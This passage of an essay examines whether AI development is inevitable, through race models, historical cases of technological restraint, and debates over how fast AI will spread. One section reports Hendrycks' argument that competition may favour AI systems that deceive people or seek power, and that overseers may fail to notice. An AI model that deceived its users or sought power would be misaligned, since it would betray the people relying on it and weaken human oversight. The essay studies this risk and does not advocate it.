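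No government stands above the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials in a race between them might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of the technology rather than lag behind a rival. The theory looks stronger here, but its first condition is about survival, and both countries have nuclear weapons that make conquest almost unthinkable. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that conquerors have very rarely wiped out a state since 1945. Rulers who fall behind today can lose influence and wealth, but they seldom lose their country to a conqueror.

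Advanced AI might make the competition as severe as any in history if the first country to build it could disarm the other. But no country has yet lost a war for lack of such a system, so elimination can't be driving governments now. They are acting on an expectation of elimination, which is a case of vicarious selection, and that expectation could be wrong.

Dafoe's theory works best for many societies over centuries, but people usually describe the AI race as involving two countries and a handful of companies over perhaps ten years. By his own argument about scale, constructivist explanations should work well here, and a few people's decisions could matter a great deal.

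On balance, neither pair of competitors fully meets the first condition. The companies compete hard, but under a government that could restrain them. No authority stands above the two powers, though neither is in much immediate danger of elimination. Competition still puts enough pressure on both pairs to distort decisions about safety, and a simple model can show how.

### A small race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

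A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e = 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose that one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the cut gains the team

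εse/μ.

But the team had a chance of 1/n of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing, at a cost of

ε/n.

Teams keep cutting as long as the gain exceeds the cost. They stop when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en),

or full safety if μ is at least en.

Two bitter rivals, with e = 1 and μ = 1, each choose s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Each still wins half the time, as it would if both were perfectly safe, but its expected payoff drops from 0.5 to 0.25 because it values a rival's success at zero. With five such teams, s falls to 0.2. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes the end of this process, in which companies neglect responsible development until even winning is barely worth it.

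The result changes if every team knows everyone's capability, because the leader then only has to worry about the runner-up. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to it. The runner-up is indifferent when s − Δ = s(1 − e), so the leader can choose s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken. A leader with a narrow lead therefore chooses a low safety level.

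The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to give the chance of disaster with μ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Nobody knows the real values of μ or e, so these percentages are useful for showing how the risk changes, not as forecasts. When two teams know nothing, halving the enmity between them eliminates the risk, and so does raising μ to 2, which makes skill more important than recklessness. Surprisingly, the teams are safest in every row of the table when they know nothing.

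The model does not prove that competition leaves nobody a choice. Within it, a team that takes full precautions by itself loses out. But Armstrong and colleagues recommend changing the conditions of the race by merging projects, which lowers the number of teams (n), and by building trust or agreeing on common aims, which lowers the enmity between them (e). They also suggest that teams could agree to be safer than the race would make them. The model leaves out treaties and regulators, so it cannot show whether teams could escape the race in practice.

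Other assumptions matter as much. One is that the disaster destroys value for every team equally. *To regulate or not* (2019), which turned to modelling because there was too little data on real AI races, instead assumes that the risk falls only on players who ignore safety. That fits a risk such as a lawsuit against one developer, whereas human extinction would harm every team. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that all players learn about safety at the same fixed rate, and suggests that a natural extension would be to let each player choose how much to invest in safety.

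The finding that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous may not hold under different assumptions either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which applies a racing model of its own to the White House accord, describes work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that choose how fast to advance under a common hazard. In their model, the firms race forever if the risk is low and don't race if it is high, but hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. That makes sense if each firm holds back only while it can see the other doing so. Secrecy therefore looks harmful once people try to reach an agreement, even if it looks helpful in a race without one. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

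### Selection among AI systems

The race model describes a single race with a finish line, but Dafoe also worried about competition that never ends. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which had published the race model, also published his *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018). The agenda lists the erosion of values through competition among the sources of extreme risk. In this situation, people repeatedly face a steep trade-off between what they care about and what would increase their power over rivals. Those who choose power gain influence, and the rest must follow or lose it.

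This is military-economic adaptationism applied to the future. It is separate from the technical problem of making AI behave, because perfectly obedient systems could still carry out a competition that leaves everyone worse off. If hospitals that replaced their nurses with machines could always undercut those that didn't, patients might lose something they valued even if every machine worked properly.

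In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that AI systems will themselves be subject to natural selection, since developers build many versions, base new ones on old ones and drop those that don't sell. He expected companies and armies that hand decisions to AI to outcompete those that keep people in charge. He also expected selection to favour selfish traits, such as a readiness to deceive people or seek power, because systems with them will spread further.

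The first half of this argument is stronger. It is Dafoe's mechanism again, with delegation to AI as the source of power, and it requires only competition and a real advantage from delegating. The second half requires an explanation of what makes an AI system spread. Customers and developers currently choose which systems to keep, and they have good reasons to reject an assistant that deceives them. Dog breeders also choose which animals to keep, and they have mostly made dogs friendlier than wolves. Hendrycks answers that people may lose this control as competition speeds up and leaves them less time to check what they are choosing, and that they can't reject deception they fail to notice.

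Bagg's objection fully applies here, because buyers want systems that are cheap, capable, obedient and trustworthy, and no one can tell from the word "fitness" which of these qualities will prevail. Hendrycks treats the outcome as open, and proposes giving AI systems better motives, constraining what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation. Bagg recommends something close to the last of these for harmful practices in general.

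### Talk of a race

If governments are responding to an expected threat, then whoever shapes that expectation has some power over the race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the language of a race is dangerous even if no race is under way, because it encourages people to cut corners on safety and treat other countries as enemies. It could also help start a race. They suggested that researchers talk about AI in ways that make cooperation easier.

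The race model gives this some support. Suppose two teams who know nothing about their capabilities begin with an enmity (e) of 0.5, and speeches and headlines then convince each of them that the other's victory would be a catastrophe. Enmity rises to 1 and the chance of disaster goes from zero to 50%, although the technology hasn't changed.

Political leaders are also receptive to claims of an AI race. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, observes that soldiers and politicians often see technology as transformative, and that military historians can slip into determinist analysis without noticing because their field has mostly avoided discussing the concept. A minister who has learned from such histories that the side with the new weapon wins will be quick to believe those claims.

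The obvious reply is that some races are real, and a government that refuses to talk about one may lose it. Japan's leaders in the 1860s were right to be alarmed. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh don't deny that companies and countries compete over AI, and they discuss the dangers of both an actual race and the rhetoric. But their argument doesn't show how much of the competition comes from the rhetoric. American officials would probably have noticed Chinese AI research even if nobody had called it a race.

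Fear of a German atomic bomb helped to launch the American bomb project, but the project continued after Germany turned out not to be competing. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that the Germans had no working bomb programme, he left Los Alamos because he no longer saw a reason for the work. Nearly all his colleagues stayed. The war with Japan was still going on, some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union, and the project had its own factories, staff and budget.

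## Have societies stopped or delayed tempting technologies?

Societies have stopped or delayed many technologies, including some worth billions of dollars a year, but they have rarely stopped everyone from building something that promised a quick military or economic advantage. With nuclear weapons, they managed only to limit how many states built them.

*The future of AI is already written* (2025) makes the boldest recent case for inevitability. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not keep it from the valley floor. They think people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses now. They argue that even if a company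 tries to build AI that only assists workers, somebody will build AI that replaces workers, because it would be far more useful. In their view, the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to do it. They expect the result to be very good.

Barnett and colleagues allow only that people can change when a technology arrives, which is close to the hard version of the autonomy claim. Carlsmith, by contrast, assigned a probability to each step of his argument, and Heilbroner limited his claim about the sequence of technological development to certain societies.

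### Parallel invention

Their main evidence is that the "tech tree is discovered, not forged". A tech tree is a diagram of which inventions depend on which earlier ones. If people discover the tree, different inventors should keep arriving at the same inventions, and they often do. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The sociologist Robert Merton thought multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once needed explaining.

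Barnett and colleagues add that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, street grids, currency and professional armies. They also infer from the chip maker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a language model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained it. But Nvidia had that revenue because people were already buying its chips, so the example shows how quickly invention follows its prerequisites, not that the prerequisites would have appeared without buyers.

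Heilbroner had also relied on multiple discoveries, but a list of them leaves out whatever nobody discovered. A simple model shows how much that could be. Suppose that, over some period, the number of people who independently make a given discovery follows a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of rare, independent events) with mean m. Then

P(nobody makes it) = e^(−m),

P(exactly one person makes it) = m·e^(−m),

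P(two or more make it) = 1 − (1 + m)·e^(−m).

With m = 2, 27% of possible discoveries would have one discoverer and 59% would have more than one. Merton would be right about the normal pattern, since 69% of the discoveries that somebody made would have more than one discoverer, but people would still miss 14% of possible discoveries. For discoveries that attract less effort, with m = 0.5, people would miss 61%.

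### Two replies

Luke Drago answered the essay section by section in *Technocalvinism*. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who is saved before they are born. Drago has a commercial interest too, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that works for individual users.

Drago begins with the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues had listed among the things that separate civilisations all developed. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of draught animals, but Drago replies that people could have pushed handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry loads rather than pull carts. He also mentions a geared computer that the ancient Greeks built to track the sky, and says that nobody made anything of similar complexity again until at least the fourteenth century.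 These examples are evidence against a fixed order of development, but not against the claim that a useful technology arrives eventually. Drago objects that this claim is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always ask for more time. Bostrom's completion conjecture has the same problem.

He also notices that the claim narrows during the essay, from technologies in general to those that offer quick, overwhelming advantages. The narrower claim is more plausible, but only if someone can identify such technologies beforehand. If every technology people gave up counts as not advantageous enough, no case could refute the claim.

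Barnett and colleagues say that countries could easily restrain nuclear power because they had coal and gas. Drago's best point is his reply that people can create a substitute, as governments and investors did when they paid for wind and solar power long before either could compete. Production grew, costs fell with experience, and fossil fuels became easier to give up. How tempting a technology is therefore depends partly on earlier choices. Drago hopes AI that assists people could improve in the same way, though he admits he can't guarantee it. The comparison has a weakness, because solar panels and coal plants produce the same electricity, whereas an AI assistant still needs a worker. Barnett and colleagues point out that someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

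His argument about recruitment is weaker. He says people who truly believed their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to do anything for it. But an outcome can be inevitable because many people will work for it, just as a party certain to win an election still needs its supporters to vote.

In another reply, *Water Above the Ocean*, the writer accepts the label of determinist and defends the shaping claim, for instance by contrasting rice, which needs shared irrigation, with wheat, which suits family farms. The shaping claim is also the writer's reason to worry about AI. If governments no longer depend on their citizens' labour, they have less reason to treat them well, and Barnett and colleagues give very little argument that things will turn out better. The writer also thinks that how a change happens matters even if the outcome is fixed, and that a fixed outcome can be delayed for a very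 long time. The British empire was bound to lose both Canada and India, but Canada left slowly and peacefully, while in India millions of people lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died.

### What makes a technology tempting

Societies can easily refrain from building technologies that nobody wants. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that people never build most of the machines they could, because most would be worthless. She argues that some kinds of AI are worthless too, because a system that would probably destroy the world when asked to do something is of no use to its makers, who are therefore under no deep economic pressure to build it. She acknowledges that this depends on the makers believing in the danger.

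She also doubts that economic forces are as strong as people assume, even when a technology is valuable. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. No one was campaigning against penicillin, and bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has tried to collect harder cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The group looks for situations in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. This excludes projects cancelled to save money. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) draws lessons from the first three case studies, which his colleague Jeffrey Heninger researched. They are the first three rows of the table.

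| Technology | How tempting was it? | Who held it back? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight | Worth perhaps $1–10 trillion a year, at a cost of $1–10 billion, but no single actor would collect the gains | Climate scientists and campaigners, who opposed experiments | Decades, though research has grown since 2006 |
| Nuclear power | Worth billions of dollars a year to some countries | Voters, legislators and regulators | Decades, in some countries |
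| Infecting volunteers to test vaccines | Very valuable to society in the covid pandemic, less so to the manufacturers | Ethics boards and medical opinion | Since the 1970s, with exceptions |
| Human cloning | Weakly, since any advantage would take decades | Legislators, scientists and public disgust | About 30 years |
| Nuclear weapons | Strongly, for states with dangerous enemies | The superpowers, a treaty and many governments' own decisions | Over 50 years, but nine states have them |
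| Biological weapons | Governments disagreed | The US president, then a treaty | Over 50 years in the United States, while the Soviet Union cheated |

Korzekwa thinks the strongest reason to doubt his cases is that it is unclear who was tempted. Testing vaccines on deliberately infected volunteers might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. But a manufacturer would not have earned much more by selling the same doses a month earlier. The regulator had even less reason to hurry, since people blame regulators for approving something harmful and rarely give them credit for approving something good. These cases show that institutions can hold back things of enormous value to society. They are weaker evidence that a company would hold back when it expects to keep the profits, as AI developers and their investors do.

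In the case of nuclear power, restraint also reinforced itself. Until about 1970, each doubling of the number of plants made the next ones cheaper. Then opposition and regulation reduced the number of new plants, so engineers learned less and costs rose. According to Korzekwa, American safety rules multiplied construction costs by ten, and it takes little opposition to stop plants that expensive. Limits on the sale of AI might slow its development in the same way, but he is very uncertain, because a developer could perhaps make a dangerous system while selling very little.

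### Cloning, bombs and germs

Barnett and colleagues call human cloning a "genuine counterexample". Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but no one is known to have cloned a person. Grace finds this notable because countries held back from such reproductive technologies without an explicit agreement, and China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. But Barnett and colleagues answer that a cloning programme would take decades or centuries to give a country an advantage, so a single generation of restraint proves little. That seems right, since a government that started cloning its best physicists today would have to wait for them to grow up, whereas a company can sell a new AI model within weeks of finishing it.

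Nuclear weapons are a better test, and people use them as evidence for both sides. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that, unless prevention efforts succeeded, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were four then, and there are nine today. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, reports in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that governments undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

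The temptation to build nuclear weapons also varied widely. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection instead of their own bombs. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted few nuclear powers, so they promoted the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and put pressure on their allies. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. The failure of Kennedy's forecast doesn't count against him, because the forecast was conditional and fear of the future he described helped governments agree on the treaty.

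Barnett and colleagues cite the same weapons as proof that control fails, because many countries built them despite international efforts. Both readings can be correct. Ten states, including South Africa, built a bomb, or roughly three in ten of the programmes Maas counts. With so many governments deciding, at least one was very likely to go ahead, as in Bostrom's argument about many independent actors.

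So restraint could succeed in most countries while the technology still came into existence. How much that restraint helps depends on the danger. Each additional nuclear power adds some risk, so keeping twenty countries from building nuclear weapons is an achievement. If one uncontrolled AI system could cause a global catastrophe, stopping twenty developers out of thirty would help much less.

Biological weapons show how an agreement can fail. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because his government thought nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned such weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. Russia's president,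 Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. Korzekwa gives the Soviet programme as his best example of a government doing in secret what others consider unethical.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so Soviet leaders could expect to get away with violating it. Grace lists biological weapons among the technologies that people have held back, but wonders whether they "just aren't useful". The Soviet effort suggests that at least one government thought they were. It also shows why detecting violations would be very important to any limit on AI. A half-built nuclear power station is easy to recognise, but as Korzekwa observes, a data centre training a new AI model may look much like one updating a search engine.

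### Counting the cases

Maas describes many other abandoned or delayed projects, and has said elsewhere that his list runs to about 160 candidates, many of which still need proper study. In England, people neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States gave up weather control after using it in Vietnam. The list also includes Tokugawa Japan's restrictions on guns, though these lasted while the country had no serious rival.

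Some of these projects were probably never very tempting. It is hard to think of a military target that needs Teller's bomb. Maas also says that electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century because American drivers thought petrol cars more masculine and better suited to touring. But the batteries of the time limited electric cars to short distances, which would have put off touring drivers even if they didn't care whether a car seemed masculine.

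Maas has a good answer to those who explain every case this way. People underestimate how often restraint has happened because they remember the dangerous weapons that were built, and unbuilt technologies leave few traces. They may also assume that an abandoned project would never have worked. Maas's own list therefore probably omits some cases.

But nobody can calculate a success rate from this list, however long it grows, without knowing how many tempting technologies people have tried to stop. Each side has collected cases that support its own argument. Maas looks for technologies that people gave up, and AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming, asking others and searching the literature. Barnett and colleagues also choose their cases by outcome, citing the printing press, which Catholic rulers failed to contain, and British textile machinery, whose designs smugglers carried abroad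 despite an export ban.

A fairer test would start from old lists of expected inventions, such as military forecasts from 1960. Judges who didn't know the outcomes could rate how tempting each item was, and researchers could then count how many had been built. Kennedy's warning has the advantage of predating the outcome, but it is a single forecast, and people may remember it mainly because it didn't come true.

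### Could people forget how to build the bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) asked in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* whether people could lose a technology they already have.

Their argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down, store and copy. Tacit knowledge is skill that people can't fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. They learn it by practice and from each other, so it can die out. If weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors for perhaps two generations, a state that wanted the bomb again would have to reinvent much of it, even with the old documents.

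Mackenzie and Spinardi's most striking evidence is the Soviet bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design that the Americans were about to test. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi note that the Soviet Union still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed. Part of that time was spent producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, so missing skill can't account for the whole delay. Britain is a better comparison because several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb, and it also took longer than the original project.

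They also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of American weapons laboratories. Some remembered a voluntary halt to testing that began in 1958. As experienced colleagues left, the younger staff increasingly trusted their computer models. When testing resumed, one explosion showed that the models had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on the weapons. This is good evidence that judgement can decay within a few years, even if a laboratory keeps all its files.

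The 1995 article, which MacKenzie reprinted in his essay collection, gives three reasons for caution. The next builders would know that a bomb is possible, they could learn some of the skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional explosives, and a crude bomb might be much easier to make than the sophisticated ones that governments have wanted. An American experiment in the 1960s adds another reason. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how the Livermore weapons laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a workable design, but nobody built the bomb, and the Soviet and British experience suggests that much of the difficulty comes after the design stage.

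MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore don't expect forgetting to be enough. Governments would also have to control the uranium and plutonium and come to believe they were safer without the weapons. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) develops a similar view from STS, treating disarmament as the "unmaking" of a large system of materials, skills, meanings and institutions.

The argument applies poorly to AI models that already exist. A trained model is a file containing its parameters, or weights. Someone who copies the file gets the working system without learning how to train one, whereas Fuchs could hand over only a description. Encryption software is probably the closest precedent. According to Barnett and colleagues, the US government classified strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, and its controls collapsed within five years as copies spread over the internet.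 Developers have already published the weights of many capable models, and nobody can recall the copies.

Tacit knowledge may matter more for models that nobody has trained yet. Drago says that talent is AI's scarcest resource, and that one researcher turned down a billion dollars from Meta. Companies wouldn't offer that much if they could get the same skill from published papers, although they may partly be paying for a lead of a few months. If large training runs stopped for decades, some of this skill would probably disappear. That loss would offer less protection if AI systems learned to do the research themselves, because the skill would also be stored in a file.

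Controlling hardware looks more promising. A copied model can't run without chips, chips eventually fail, and very few firms know how to make the most advanced ones. Chips could therefore play part of the role that uranium and plutonium play in nuclear arms control, though people already own millions of them for other purposes.

### When stopping is possible

All these cases involve what is now called the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to see why they should. By the time the harm is obvious, the technology has gained momentum, and changing it is slow and expensive.

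In a small field, a few scientists can decide which research is respectable. The history of geoengineering fits this pattern. In 2006 the climate scientist Paul Crutzen published an article on cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold. Early restraint also requires little sacrifice, because the field is still small. In the 1970s, biologists organised a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and then agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California. They acted because they suspected a danger, before any accident had happened and while few jobs or products depended on the work.

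Restricting a technology on suspicion can do harm, because the suspicion may be wrong or the caution excessive. Grace says that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while infections killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows how many of them a vaccine would have saved.

Stopping a technology already in wide use is difficult but possible. Industry had used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators and spray cans for decades before scientists found that they damaged the ozone layer and governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them. Manufacturers were able to develop substitutes, which supports Drago's point. AI Impacts lists these chemicals as a plausible case of resisted temptation but has not yet investigated it.

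AI presents both halves of the dilemma at once, because researchers still disagree about what the most advanced systems will do, and many people have already built careers and companies on the technology. Korzekwa doubts that a taboo like the one on geoengineering would work at this stage. The Verfassungsblog essay adds that governments found it easier to abandon projects that would take many years and earn nothing along the way, whereas AI companies can sell what they build at each step. But hospitals and banks can't yet depend on a model that hasn't been trained, so declining to train the next one should cause less disruption than withdrawing it after a year of use. The best time to stop may therefore recur with each generation of models.

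Collingridge advised preferring technologies whose mistakes people can correct easily. This works for harms that grow gradually. For someone worried about radioactive waste, two nuclear power stations are about twice as bad as one, so a country that builds half as many avoids about half the problem. Korzekwa warns that AI may be different, because a single powerful system might endanger the whole world. In that case, even restraint as strong as that on nuclear power would not be enough.

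## How far do capabilities decide what happens to society?

Capabilities do most to decide what happens to society when people can use them without anyone else's cooperation. A burglar who learns to open a new kind of lock can use the skill the same night, whereas a hospital that buys a diagnostic program has to test it, retrain its doctors and satisfy a regulator. The shaping claim, that technology determines how society changes, is therefore more plausible for uses of AI that need little cooperation from others.

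### Bridges, tomatoes and bombs

Scholars of technology also hold that artefacts constrain people. Winner made the best-known case for this in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). He agreed that studying the social system around a technology usefully corrected naive determinism. But he argued that, taken literally, this approach implied that "technical things do not matter at all", and that researchers would have nothing left to explain once they had found the powerful people behind a machine. He later accused constructivists of neglecting what machines do to people.

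Winner's most famous example is the roughly two hundred low overpasses on the parkways of Long Island, New York. Some had only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for the twelve-foot buses of the time. Drawing on Robert Caro's biography of Robert Moses, the official who had the overpasses built, Winner argued that Moses meant to keep out poor and Black people, who normally used public transport, and that the bridges limited their access to the park at Jones Beach. The sociologist Bernward Joerges objected in 1999 that the authorities already banned buses from the parkways and that other roads led to the beach. If so, the bridges added only permanence, but that can matter a great deal, because officials can repeal a ban much faster than they can raise two hundred bridges.

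Machines can also change society without anybody intending it, as the mechanical tomato harvester did in California. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, which made economic sense only on large farms. According to Winner, the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Small growers were free not to buy the harvester, but they couldn't compete with farms that had it.

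Winner went further and argued that some technologies require a particular kind of politics, or at least suit it very well. Any government that owns an atomic bomb, for example, needs a strict chain of command to control it. The argument is much weaker for nuclear power. Winner quotes the environmentalist Denis Hayes, who thought that a country might be able to rely safely on it as its main source of energy "only in a totalitarian state", but France has drawn most of its electricity from nuclear plants for decades and is still a democracy.

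### From the laboratory to the economy

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. They explicitly reject technological determinism. They argue that even if AI methods improve very quickly, the economic effects will come slowly, because people have to complete several further steps, each with its own speed limit. The examples in the table come from slides by Narayanan, which the World Bank published under the same title.

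| Stage | What people do | Example | What slows them down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Develop methods that give AI new capabilities | Large language models | Research and computing power |
| Innovation | Turn the methods into products | A code editor with AI built in | Testing, above all where mistakes are costly |
| Adoption | Decide to use a product | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning new habits and avoiding new risks |
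| Diffusion | Adapt organisations, norms and laws as use spreads | Software tailored to each person | Reorganising work and changing the rules |

Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, largely for safety reasons. The software company Epic sold hospitals a more complex tool for predicting sepsis. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the test data partly revealed the answer.

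Progress can be very fast where mistakes do no harm. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess in hours by playing against itself. Engineers improved self-driving cars through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because the cars had to practise on real roads.

Organisations also take time to change. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, electricity did little for productivity. The gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines, trained workers differently and gave them more autonomy. Landes (1980), writing about poor countries, observed that capital, materials and labour had proved easier to transfer than knowledge or values.

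AI may spread faster than electricity did, since people can use a chatbot without rebuilding a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that having access to a product is different from using it. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that institutions can deliberately slow the later stages. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, new rules introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast.

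### The reply from *AI 2027*

*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply by Scott Alexander and several colleagues, argues that people often adopt AI without waiting for their institutions, as when doctors and lawyers consult chatbots at work. The *AI 2027* scenario, which Alexander co-wrote, also depends very little on adoption by hospitals or law firms. Its decisive changes happen inside an AI company, which can use its own systems for research as soon as they are good enough. Those systems would then help remove obstacles to adoption elsewhere, and governments racing each other might waive their usual rules. The scenario imagines special economic zones where robots build more robot factories.

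Narayanan and Kapoor reject this at an early step, because they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. In a joint article in November 2025, members of both camps agreed that they expected AI to behave like a normal technology until somebody built a system that was general in a strong sense, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. So the two camps disagree mainly about whether and when anyone will build such a system, and much less about how hospitals adopt software.

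Adoption across the economy in 2026 looks fairly slow. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) cites Census figures showing that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, the share would take almost ten years to reach 80%, although adoption often speeds up in the middle. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were extending their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

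The gap between capability and results appears even in software, where AI is strongest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, September 2026). There are also signs of harm to some workers. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

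Adoption looks very different inside an AI company. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), said that its model Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is self-reported, and writing code is only part of research, but it fits the claim that the people who build AI can adopt it much faster than everyone else. Economy-wide figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's account of ordinary firms, but they can't show whether a laboratory's automated research will make those firms' pace of adoption irrelevant. The blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly accepts that institutions slow adoption but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor still understate AI's impact.

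### Uses that don't wait for institutions

Slow adoption offers much less protection against criminals. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan write that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow adoption process that organisations do. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can prepare.

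Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is software that finds security flaws automatically. It has outperformed unaided people for years, and anybody can download it. Attackers could use it, but defenders had better access to their own systems and made it a standard tool. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI could follow the same course if governments invest in what they call resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They propose, for example, helping schools, hospitals and power companies find their own weaknesses, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

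They prefer resilience to restricting AI models because they think restrictions would delay the spread of similar capabilities by only a few months. If that is right, the capability will arrive whatever any single government does, and a government can choose only how well to prepare people for it. Two of determinism's critics are therefore making a soft version of the shaping claim. They also admit that the US federal government is not known for coordinating well, as resilience requires, so their preferred defence is less certain than the threat.

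### Losing influence gradually

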